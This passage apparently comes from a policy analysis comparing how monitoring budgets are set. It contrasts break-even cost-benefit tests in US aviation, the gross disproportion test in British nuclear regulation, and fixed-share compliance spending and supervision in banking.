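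Hardened cockpit doors are much more cost-effective than air marshals. In an earlier study, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), Stewart and Mueller estimated that the doors cost $40 million a year and reduce risk by 16.67 percent. They calculated the cost per life saved rather than a break-even number of attacks. They assumed that, without the new security, an attack like September 11 would kill 3,000 people every ten years, or an average of 300 a year. The doors would save 50 of those lives a year at $800,000 each, whereas marshals would save five at $180 million each. With the later study's figure of $50 billion in losses per attack, the doors would break even if there would otherwise be about one attack every 200 years.

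| Measure | Cost per year | Risk reduction | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | One every 50 years |
| Secondary cockpit barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | One every 200 years |
| Hardened cockpit doors | $40 million | 16.67% | One every 200 years |

Stewart and Mueller also examined a package that added secondary barriers, which are light gates that block the aisle while the cockpit door is open. The package doubled the budget for armed pilots and cut the budget for marshals by 75 percent, or $900 million. Restoring that $900 million would reduce the risk by only another 0.1 of a percentage point. By the marginal rule, the money would be worth spending only if there were about 18 attempts a year.

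### Objections to the break-even method

The main objection is that marshals may deter attacks as well as stop them, and a deterred attack leaves no record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2017) that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the marshal service, had no information on whether the service deterred attacks. Officials nevertheless called deterrence one of its primary contributions. The service then cost about $800 million a year. The TSA later studied how attackers respond to visible security, and the GAO accepted that work as sufficient. But in July 2024 an inspector general found that the TSA still had no baseline goals for measuring the marshals' day-to-day effectiveness, according to Government Executive's *TSA hasn’t assessed whether deploying air marshals to the border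 negatively impacts air security* (2024).

By this formula, the marshals would have to stop or deter 24 percent of attempts to justify $1.2 billion a year, if there would otherwise be one attempt every ten years. They could deter attacks even on flights they don't cover, since hijackers don't know which flights they are on. Still, 24 percent is a lot for a service that covers perhaps one flight in twenty.

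Critics can also object that the inputs are guesses, though better guesses would probably not change the verdict on either doors or marshals. Stewart and Mueller call their own probabilities uncertain and subjective, and they assume that the layers of security work independently. In the 2008 study, the figure for doors comes from assuming that screening before boarding stops half of all plots and then dividing the other half equally among doors, marshals, and passengers and crew. The doors would still cost less than $10 million per life saved if they reduced the risk by only 1.33 percent. Even if both the risk reduction and the loss were doubled, marshals would break even only if there were more than one attack every two years.

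A bigger problem for the doors is that nobody included the cost of accidents they contribute to. Thurber (2025), in *Will Secondary Doors Be a Flying Jail Cell?*, points out that locked cockpit doors have already contributed to one accident and nearly to another. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. At the current US price, those deaths amount to $2.1 billion. One such crash every 50 years would roughly double the yearly cost of the doors, which would then need to stop an attack about every 100 years to be worthwhile. They probably still would be, but by a smaller margin than the original figures suggest.

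The FAA has used the same method. Thurber quotes its conclusion that completely effective secondary barriers would be worth their cost if there were at least one attempted attack every 150 years. In 2023 the FAA required them on newly built passenger airliners, as Congress had ordered. Pilots' unions asked for them on existing aircraft too, but the agency said this would need a separate rule.

### What the government spends on aviation oversight

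US government oversight of aviation safety probably costs less than 1 percent of passenger airlines' revenue, which is something like $250 billion a year. The FAA office that certifies and inspects airlines and aircraft had 7,477 staff in January 2026, according to the FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan*. If each employee costs about $250,000 a year including overheads, which is a rough assumption, the office costs about $1.9 billion a year. Air traffic controllers also watch aircraft and act on what they see, so they could count as monitoring too. If we include them by using the FAA's whole request of $22.4 billion in its *FY 2027 President's Budget Submission*, the share rises to about 9 percent.

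Neither percentage includes what airlines spend on their own maintenance inspections, audits and safety departments, or what manufacturers spend on testing their own designs. A low percentage therefore doesn't show that aviation needs little monitoring.

A budget increase is easier to judge. The FAA wants another $39 million for overseeing aviation safety and commercial space flight, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Hiring 2,300 Air Traffic Controllers in Budget Request* (2026). At the value the department assigns to preventing a death, the increase would break even if it prevented about three deaths a year.

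### Delegated oversight and the 737 MAX

The FAA also authorises manufacturers' employees to carry out many certification checks on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, so the agency saves the cost of hiring engineers to do the work. These employees often know the aircraft better than a government engineer would, but they work for the company whose design they are checking.

Boeing's 737 MAX went into service in 2017 with new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. It also described signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who were doing the FAA's checks.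 A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA.

At the current value of a prevented death, the 346 deaths in the MAX crashes amount to $4.9 billion. The FAA's whole aircraft certification service received $379.2 million for 2026, according to the industry association AIA. If the FAA had needed to double that service to do the delegated work itself, the extra spending would break even by preventing 27 deaths a year, or one loss the size of the MAX crashes every 13 years. This assumes that government engineers would have caught the fault, which is uncertain. Most of the victims were from outside the United States, so an analysis that counted only Americans would greatly understate the cost of delegation.

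Congress responded in 2020 with a law requiring manufacturers to have safety management systems, including confidential employee reporting and a code of ethics. The FAA's 2024 rule gives existing manufacturers until May 2027 to put these systems in place. In January 2024, before that rule came out, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Accident investigators blamed Boeing's manufacturing controls and criticised the FAA's surveillance of the company.

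The FAA has kept delegation but changed how it uses its own staff. After the 737 MAX crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it returned part of that job to Boeing, saying that FAA inspectors could then spend more time watching production. Broderick reports in *FAA Seeks Slight Funding Boost For Modernization And Safety* that the agency's 2027 budget request adds positions for inspecting Boeing and other manufacturers.

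### Why the method works in aviation

The FAA can do these calculations because crashes are hard to hide and investigators usually establish a cause soon afterwards. For the 2024 rule, it could review each accident from a five-year period and judge whether a safety management system might have prevented it. The TSA has no comparable record of incidents for air marshals, so its critics have had to use assumptions.

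Investigations also depend on equipment such as flight recorders, whose value is hard to include in a cost-benefit test. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, urged the FAA to count the benefit of discovering risks that nobody would have identified without recorder data. The Air Current reports that the FAA did not attempt this for another six years. It adds that agencies rarely check whether a rule had the costs and benefits they predicted, so they have made less use of aviation's long accident record to test their forecasts than they could have.

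Agreement on the value of a statistical life, the price an analysis puts on preventing a death, also matters. The FAA takes its value from the Department of Transportation, so neither the agency nor an airline can change the result of an analysis by choosing a different value. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026), which regulates household goods, withdrew its own guidance on the value and returned to a method consistent with other federal agencies', partly because the guidance could appear to inflate benefits to support rules the commission wanted.

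## The disproportion view: nuclear safety spending beyond break-even

The FAA weighs a dollar of cost against a dollar of benefit. Under the gross disproportion test, British nuclear operators can be required to adopt a safety measure even if it costs two or three times its benefit.

The main argument for this rule is that people living near a reactor did not consent to the risk, while the power company chose to run it and earns money from it. If the company could stop at break-even, it could save £1.1 million by leaving its neighbours with £1 million of expected harm. Supporters of the rule think that is unfair, even though the saving is larger than the harm. They also distrust the company's estimates of the risk from rare accidents, because it has a reason to keep them low, especially where the law caps what it must pay after an accident.

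Most of the disputed spending is on equipment and design, but the same test determines how much inspection and radiation monitoring an operator has to pay for.

### From a coal mine to Sizewell B

In 1949 the Court of Appeal decided the case of a miner named Edwards, who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make every such roadway secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a legal summary, an owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. Lord Justice Asquith said this meant weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner had a defence only if there was "a gross disproportion between them", so a cost slightly above the benefit was not enough.

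The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to their workers and to everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable". The nuclear industry usually calls this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The courts have never said how large a disproportion has to be before it is gross. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has no formula either. Its guidance for inspectors gives rules of thumb from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. For risks to workers, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if it costs more than 3 times its benefits. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high.

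These factors fit the argument from consent only loosely. Workers chose the job and receive wages for it, yet their factor can be higher than the one for neighbours who face a low risk. The level of risk seems to matter more than consent, and HSE says that a higher risk justifies a higher factor.

### A £6 million measure

Suppose a safety measure costs £6 million and prevents £2 million of expected harm. Its cost is three times its benefit.

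| Factor | Most the operator must spend | Decision on the £6 million measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 million | May refuse |
| 3 | £6 million | Must adopt, but only just |
| 10 | £20 million | Must adopt |

With a factor of 3, the measure is exactly at the limit. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's approach, treats a measure as not worth doing only if the ratio of costs to benefits exceeds the factor. A cost of £6.1 million would therefore reverse the decision, as would a small change in the estimated harm, which is usually less certain than the cost.

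A factor of 10 does not multiply the whole budget by 10. In the simple model from the cost-benefit section, each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining loss. An operator with a factor of *F* keeps spending until the next dollar prevents only 1/*F* dollars of loss, so the budget becomes

*z*\* = ln(*FkE*)/*k*

For an expected loss of $500,000 and a monitor whose first dollar prevents $10 of loss, the results are:

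| Factor | Budget | Share of expected loss | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $115,000 | 23% | $50,000 |
| 3 | $170,000 | 34% | $17,000 |
| 10 | $230,000 | 46% | $5,000 |

The factor of 10 doubles the budget and removes nine-tenths of the loss that would otherwise remain. The extra $115,000 prevents $45,000 of loss. The budget also exceeds the original 37 percent ceiling, because the factor raises that ceiling to *F*/e.

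Gordon and Loeb made the same adjustment for outsiders' losses, using 1 + γ instead of *F*. But British operators already have to count harm to the public in full, so for them *F* adds a margin beyond that harm.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify that margin. If a measure is equally likely to prevent £1 million or £3 million of harm, its expected benefit is £2 million, and the cost-benefit rule already uses that figure. A factor of 3 would make sense if the true benefit tended to be three times what operators estimated. HSE's guidance does not derive its factors from any such error, and they are best read as a judgement about fairness and caution.

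### How the British regulator applies the test

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain. Its current guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, dates from October 2025 and keeps the gross disproportion test. It also repeats the Sizewell B factors, which it presents as suggestions by John Locke, a former head of HSE. But ONR treats the test mainly as a matter of reasoned argument. An operator has to explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do so. A cost-benefit calculation can support that explanation but is not enough on its own.

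An operator can count lost profit as a cost, for example if it has to shut down a reactor to install a safety measure. It cannot argue that it can't afford the measure, because ONR holds rich and poor operators to the same standard.

Often nobody does the calculation. If similar sites already use a control that reduces the risk enough, ONR calls it "relevant good practice" and normally expects an operator to match it or show that something else works as well. This saves effort where the hazard is familiar. For new kinds of hazard, ONR accepts that good practice is only a starting point.

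ONR also has to decide where to concentrate its inspectors. It sets nine numerical targets, each with an upper level, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a lower level, below which it is "broadly acceptable". ONR will not usually press for improvements below the lower level, although the operator's legal duty continues. These thresholds go back to HSE (1988), which published a framework for tolerable risk after the Sizewell B inquiry recommended one.

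Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, reports that in practice the disproportion factor is 10 at the upper level and 1 at the lower. A factor of 1 is break-even, so the lower figure conflicts with HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which states that the disproportion must always be gross.

### The American test

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must require whatever safety measures are necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that it may not consider cost when deciding what those are. Under its backfit rule, the NRC can impose further measures on an existing plant only if they would substantially increase protection and that increase would justify the cost.

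To calculate benefits, the NRC puts a dollar value on radiation dose, measured in person-rems. One person-rem is one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The NRC used $1,000 per person-rem from the 1970s, then raised the figure to $2,000 in 1995 and $5,200 in 2022. The current figure is the product of a $9 million value of a statistical life and a 0.058 percent chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer. If the NRC used the Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, the figure would be about $8,200.

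In British terms, the American disproportion factor is unlimited for measures needed for adequate protection and 1 for measures beyond it. The NRC would normally not require an existing American plant to adopt a measure that cost $6 million and prevented $2 million of harm, unless it decided that adequate protection depended on the measure.

The rule mattered after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. NRC staff recommended filters for the emergency vents on boiling-water reactors with older containment designs, at about $15 million per reactor. They estimated that the benefits were worth less than the cost, so they relied on advantages they could not put a dollar value on, such as another layer of protection if others failed. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents without requiring filters, and in 2015 they dropped the filter proposal. With a disproportion factor, the staff would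 not have needed the benefits to match the cost.

The United States has had a separate rule for routine radiation exposure. Operators must keep doses below legal limits and then reduce them further, to a level "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. This resembles the British duty, although it does not require the disproportion to be gross.

### What a reactor pays for oversight

In recent years the NRC has charged each operating power reactor an annual fee of a little over $5 million. It also bills about $300 an hour for inspections and licensing work at a particular plant. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour earns roughly $315 million a year, so the annual fee is about 1.6 percent of its revenue.

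Some of this money pays for resident inspectors. The NRC normally stations at least two at each plant, where they watch operators, check equipment and records, and respond to incidents. They can go anywhere on the site without notice. The NRC moves them after several years so that they don't become too close to the staff they inspect. The plant pays for their time, but they work for the government, unlike the employees Boeing pays to do certification checks for the FAA.

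The annual fee looks small compared with the possible damage. The Japanese government's estimates of the cost of Fukushima are around $200 billion. For an accident that costly, a $5 million fee breaks even if oversight lowers the yearly chance of one by 1 in 40,000. The world's power reactors have had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 10,000. If that were the risk at an American plant without oversight, the NRC would have to remove a quarter of it for the fee to break even.

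Engineers' estimates for American plants are usually much lower, often below 1 in 100,000 a year. Removing all of that risk would be worth less than $2 million a year. But those estimates assume that operators maintain the plant and follow the rules, so they approximate the residual loss. To judge the fee, we would need to know how much more dangerous the same plant would be without inspectors, and nobody has measured that.

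### Spending on tiny doses

Critics' evidence is strongest at very low doses. ONR's lower target for someone living near a nuclear site is 0.02 millisieverts a year. Fingleton, an economist who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, explains that the target comes from two figures. HSE treats a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death as broadly acceptable, and regulators assume that the risk of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by 5 percent per sievert, however small the dose. Dividing the one-in-a-million risk by 5 percent per sievert gives 0.02 millisieverts.

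The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times the target. Fingleton argues that such a low target makes plants more expensive without meaningfully improving health. ONR's predecessor lowered some dose targets in 2006 because doses in the industry had fallen, although the estimated risk of radiation had hardly changed.

Defenders reply that inspectors use the lower targets only to decide when to stop asking for more. Fingleton answers that operators treat the targets as objectives anyway, because an operator can spend longer arguing with a regulator than building what it thinks the regulator wants.

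One example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Japanese design assessed in Britain in the 2010s. Its designers added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of two areas, which cut the dose to the public by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, compares the reduction to the dose from eating a banana. He also partly defends ONR, on the grounds that other designs had met the same requirement and waiving it for one company would have looked like favouritism.

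The gross disproportion test would probably not have required these filters. If 10,000 people each avoided that dose every year for 60 years, the total benefit at the NRC's price would be about $31,000. Even a factor of 10 would justify spending only about $310,000, and the factor of 2 used for low public risks would justify only $62,000. Nuclear-grade filtration for two areas almost certainly costs more. The overspending came from following precedent without calculating whether the benefit justified the cost.

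Other evidence supports this. Fingleton found that most ALARP assessments rest on qualitative arguments and rarely include a cost-benefit analysis. NERA's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* recommended that ONR learn more about the costs its decisions impose and refine its guidance on gross disproportion. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less stringent earthquake protection on a new building.

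### Whether small doses do harm

If small doses are harmless, even a factor of 1 is too strict, because spending to avoid them prevents no harm. The linear no-threshold model is the assumption that every dose adds some risk. According to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026), radiation clearly causes cancer at high doses, but below a few hundred millirem (a few millisieverts) it is hard to tell its effects from those of other causes.

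Fairlie (2026), in *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation*, points out that the standard risk estimates come mainly from about 80,000 atomic bomb survivors, who received their dose in under a second. Nuclear workers are a closer match for people exposed at low dose rates. In 2023, Richardson and colleagues reported that among about 310,000 nuclear workers in Britain, France and the United States, deaths from solid cancers rose with cumulative dose, including at low doses. Fairlie sees the much larger Million Person Study of American workers and veterans as further evidence against relaxing safety standards. That study has not yet produced a combined risk estimate, so it can't settle how strict the standards should be.

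Webb (2026), in *Radiation Protection*, argues that current limits underestimate the danger and should be tighter. McGuire reports that even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new reactors, wants the NRC to keep the no-threshold model.

World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the World Nuclear Association, which represents nuclear companies, considers radiation rules inconsistent. Nobody controls the doses that people receive from food, the environment or flights, but regulators control planned exposures from nuclear sites however small they are. The association wants spending to go where it gives real protection. Someone who holds the disproportion view can accept that aim and still defend the difference in treatment, because a company decides to release radiation from its site, while nobody decides to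 have natural background radiation. That justifies a higher disproportion factor, but it doesn't make a negligible harm any larger.

### Plants never built

Strict rules can also cause deaths if they stop or delay reactors and dirtier plants supply the electricity. *Electricity Generation and Health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimates deaths per terawatt-hour in Europe at about 25 for coal, 3 for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear, mostly from air pollution. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. To save lives overall, a safety requirement that delayed it by a year would have to prevent more than 20 expected deaths if gas replaced its output, and about 200 if coal did. Newer fossil-fuel plants are cleaner, so these thresholds would be lower today.

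After Fukushima, the German government decided to phase out nuclear power. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. They estimated that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. The study shows that losing nuclear power can cause deaths, but it does not show that expensive safety rules keep reactors from operating, because Germany closed its reactors for political reasons.

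That link is harder to establish. Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since Sizewell B in 1995, and Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. The review blames much of this on regulation, along with indecisive government and companies that face little competition to make them cut costs. The boiling-water reactor with the extra filters won British design approval in 2017, but in 2020 Hitachi abandoned its plan to build it in Wales because it could not arrange finance.

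Stirling and Johnstone object in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. If wind and solar farms would have replaced the missing reactors, few people would die from the delay. The strength of a criticism based on those deaths therefore depends on what else a country would build.

The British test counts only the operator's own costs against a safety measure, so it leaves out the harm from burning more gas during delays. ONR's guide states that the regulator has no authority to consider national needs such as decarbonisation. A disproportion factor makes this omission more serious because it requires the operator to spend further past break-even without counting the harm from delay.

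### What the two governments have changed

President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC in May 2025. The order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and, according to the NRC's summary, required the commission to reconsider both the no-threshold model and ALARA. The resulting proposal, announced on July 1, 2026, would drop ALARA but keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public (NRC, 2026).

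McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reports that facilities would instead follow a "graded approach", with stricter measures as workers' potential doses approach the limits. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. The proposal would also raise the thresholds for radioactive releases, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) adds that existing operators could keep their current programmes, so any savings would probably come first at new plants.

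In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey says ALARA was a fair idea but forced companies into ever stricter measures, partly because people disagreed about what was reasonable. NRC chairman Ho Nieh likewise says the commission is only removing ambiguity. But the proposal to drop ALARA keeps the no-threshold model, under which doses below the limits still cause some cancers. Operators might no longer have to make even cheap dose reductions that are worth more than they cost. A published price per person-rem would also have removed the ambiguity, while still requiring those reductions.

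Beyond Nuclear International's *Reframing radiation exposure as a “benefit”* (2026) criticises the NRC's draft analysis for listing increased exposure among the rule's benefits. In a cost-benefit test, the money saved is the benefit and the extra exposure is a cost, even if a small one. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2026.

In Britain, Fingleton's review noted that the case law is inconsistent and recommended replacing gross disproportion with ordinary proportionality. In a 2011 Supreme Court case about knitting-factory workers' hearing loss, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the recommendation as an attempt to put that remark into effect. Fingleton also wanted regulators to presume that a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level is already ALARP.

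The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle, but its detailed plan, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), was more cautious. The government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation while maintaining the current level of protection. It kept the no-threshold model and the dose limits, and asked an expert panel to define tolerable risk by June. It also promised to let ONR consider climate, growth and national security, which would address the gap over delayed plants. The plan accidentally reverses the test it is meant to define, by asking whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost.

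Progress since then has been slow. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant headway and that some definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. ONR moved faster on matters it controls. It issued a policy clarifying that relevant good practice is not a legal requirement, and World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that it also revised its guidance on safety cases, in which operators justify their safety measures. Its new assessment principles are due in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). In November, Bradstock (2026) reported in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* that the government aims to finish the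 whole overhaul by the end of 2027.

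## The fixed-share view: banking compliance as a percentage of costs

An operator who follows the fixed-share rule doesn't have to estimate harm. At a share of 10 percent, the company in the earlier example spends $100,000 a year on monitoring, whatever the chance of an accident.

Supporters can defend ignoring that chance on the grounds that nobody knows it and that a company, like a nuclear operator, has a reason to underestimate it. With a fixed share, an auditor only has to compare two amounts in the company's accounts.

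The rule also makes it harder for competition to drive down monitoring spending. Suppose two companies sell the same service, and each spends $1 million on agents and $100,000 on monitoring. If one stops monitoring, its costs fall by about 9 percent, and it can undercut its competitor until that company stops too. If a regulator requires both to spend the same share of their costs on monitoring, neither can gain this advantage.

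A fixed share could be the best budget if every action carried the same risk and cost the same to run and to check. Doubling the number of actions would then double the running cost, the expected loss and the right amount of monitoring. The rule goes wrong to the extent that these three change at different rates.

Banking offers the best data on the fixed-share view. Banks spend heavily on compliance, meaning everything they do to follow regulations, including checking customers, watching transactions and reporting to the authorities. No US law sets the percentage of its costs a bank must spend on compliance, so the percentages below are what banks spent to meet other requirements. They still show whether one share could suit all banks.

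### What community banks spend

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of the state officials who license and oversee banks, runs a yearly survey of community banks, which are mostly small, local lenders. CSBS chief economist Siems analysed the surveys from 2015 to 2024 in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (2025). Between 370 and 606 banks answered each year, roughly one in ten US commercial banks. Bankers estimated how much of their spending in five categories went on compliance. Siems matched their answers to the banks' financial reports, sorted the banks into four groups by assets, and compared the smallest group with the largest.

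| Type of spending | Share spent on compliance, smallest banks | Share spent on compliance, largest banks surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |

Each range runs from the lowest yearly average to the highest. The smallest banks reported a larger share in every category in every year. These differences were statistically significant in every year for all categories except legal spending, where only the 2017 difference was significant. The 2016 difference in accounting was only weakly significant.

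All of these figures are bankers' own estimates. Banks also chose whether to answer, and a banker who wants lighter regulation has a reason to guess high. That could inflate every number in the table, but it would produce the gap between small and large banks only if small banks exaggerated more. They may do so to some extent, but exaggeration is unlikely to explain the whole gap in consulting, which was never less than 19.8 percentage points.

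*Too Small to Scale*, Siems and Ross's summary of the same research, acknowledges that one banker may label as "compliance" what another labels as "operations". This weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check a fixed share. An operator that fell short of 10 percent could relabel ordinary work as monitoring, for example by counting engineers who read an agent's records to fix bugs. To check the share, an auditor would need a definition of monitoring as well as the accounts.

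Compliance also covers much more than watching for crime. In the association's next survey, banks attributed 25 percent of their compliance expenses to money-laundering rules, slightly less than to general safety and soundness and slightly more than to consumer protection (CSBS, 2025). If the same split applies to payroll, a small bank that spends 13 percent of its payroll on compliance spends about 3 percent of its payroll on money-laundering controls.

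### Why the share falls with size

Some compliance costs are the same for a bank of any size. Each bank needs somebody who understands the rules and a system for filing reports, and a bank with five times the business doesn't need five of each. If a bank has a fixed compliance cost *F* and also spends a proportion *c* of its payroll *P*, the share of payroll that goes on compliance is

*F*/*P* + *c*

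Suppose *F* is $200,000 and *c* is 5 percent. A bank with a payroll of $2 million then spends $300,000 on compliance, or 15 percent of its payroll. A bank with a payroll of $10 million spends $700,000, or 7 percent. These shares are close to those in the survey, even though both banks do the same checking for each dollar of payroll.

No single percentage suits both banks. A 7 percent rule would have the smaller bank spend $140,000, which is less than the fixed cost. A 15 percent rule would have the larger bank spend $1.5 million, more than twice what it needs. A regulator could instead require a fixed sum plus a percentage, but would then have to find out what the cheapest adequate system costs.

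The survey can't show how far the share falls at national banks, because the lower limit of its largest size group is only $441 million to $922 million in assets, depending on the year. A 2020 Government Accountability Office study covered 11 banks of very different sizes. Anti-money-laundering controls cost about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest.

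Siems and Ross conclude that regulators should consider simpler requirements and less frequent examinations for small, low-risk banks. The survey supports part of this argument by showing that the burden is uneven. But it measures only compliance costs, so it can't show whether small banks spend too much or large banks too little.

### How supervisors divide their own hours

In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) studied the hours that Federal Reserve staff spent supervising about 770 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 1998 and 2014. All had at least $1 billion in assets. Those with less than $10 billion received about 310 hours a year on average, and larger ones about 6,900.

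Among banks with the same safety rating, supervisory hours rose almost in proportion to assets, which is the pattern a fixed share would produce. Eisenbach and colleagues argue that it instead results from two opposite effects. Larger banks need fewer hours relative to their size, and a bank with 10 percent more assets needs only about 6 percent more hours for the same result. But supervisors care disproportionately about trouble at large banks, because it can spread to the rest of the economy, so they spend the saved hours watching those banks more closely.

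Supervisors also depart from a fixed share when a bank is in poor condition. The Fed rates holding companies from 1 (safest) to 5, and those rated 4 or 5 received more than three times as many supervisory hours as those rated 1.

The benefit of supervisory hours is hard to measure because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful. The researchers therefore used differences in hours that were unrelated to a bank's own condition. For example, a bank receives less attention when other banks in the same Fed district need more.

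They estimated that doubling a bank's hours would reduce its chance of severe stress the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. Severe stress means that the bank fails or is rated 4 or 5. The reduction was close to zero for banks rated 1 and about 8 points for those rated 3 or worse.

The researchers also simulated supervision that ignored ratings, which is close to what a fixed share of assets would produce. The average chance of severe stress rose by about 0.39 percentage points, with no change in total hours. It fell by about 0.17 points when the simulated supervisors responded fully to risk. Real supervisors did much better than a size-based rule but still gave risky banks too little time, at least if the aim was to keep as many banks as possible out of trouble.

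A budget based on size would also have worked poorly in the 2008 financial crisis, because it would have grown when new institutions such as Goldman Sachs came under the Fed's supervision but not when existing banks became riskier. The Fed increased its supervisory staff by about half, but only gradually. The researchers estimate that having the 2014 level of staff from 2007 would have reduced bank distress by about 10 percent over the period.

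Last, they calculate the effect of raising the total budget by 1 percent. The Fed spent $1.6 billion on supervision and regulation in 2017, less than 0.01 percent of the $19 trillion in assets at the companies it supervised. A 1 percent increase would have cost $16 million and reduced expected bankruptcy costs by roughly $270 million. Two other agencies share the work, and raising their budgets by 1 percent too would bring the cost of the increase to $47 million.

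This estimate is probably too high, because it applies the average fall in failure risk to every dollar of assets, while the largest banks hold most of the assets and failed less often. But the benefit would still exceed the cost if it were a fifth as large. The budget's share of assets can't show this. It requires an estimate of how much harm the next hour of monitoring prevents, which the fixed-share rule is supposed to make unnecessary.

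### Money-laundering controls

When a criminal launders money through a bank, the bank may lose nothing and even earn fees, while the victims of the original crime bear the harm. The external-loss ratio, γ, is therefore very high.

US law has required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the 1970s. Banks also have to report transactions that look suspicious. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, count about 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. More kinds of business now have to file these reports, but banks also file far more than they did. Judge and Kashyap can't tell from the data whether banks are catching more crime or filing weak reports to protect themselves.

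The best-known attack on these controls is Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). According to figures from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), the authorities recover about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals generate each year, or 0.1 percent. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, a hundred times what the authorities recover. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and the findings can't be definitive. The blog post is less cautious and calls for governments to scrap the key laws.

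Recovered money is a poor measure of the controls' benefit because it leaves out the crimes they deter. Judge and Kashyap point out that a very effective system might recover little because criminals had stopped trying, while a poor one might recover large sums because so much criminal money passed through it. They think the present system is far from its potential but clearly better than none. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 staff at six law enforcement agencies, in which 72 percent said they had used banks' reports in existing cases. The survey shows that the reports are useful, but not whether they are worth their cost.

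By Pol's figures, the controls cost $297 billion a year more than they recover. If each dollar of criminal income represents a dollar of harm, the controls would break even by deterring enough crime to keep criminal income about 9 percent lower than it would otherwise be. The threshold would be lower for crimes such as human trafficking, where the harm is much greater than the profit. Nobody has measured how much the controls actually reduce criminal income, so Pol's comparison doesn't show that they waste money.

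The cost is uncertain as well. A widely cited figure of $274 billion worldwide in 2022 comes from a survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the US Treasury plans to survey compliance costs, starting with a pilot among money services businesses, such as firms that transfer money or cash cheques. Even if the survey expands as planned, it will cover only financial companies other than banks.

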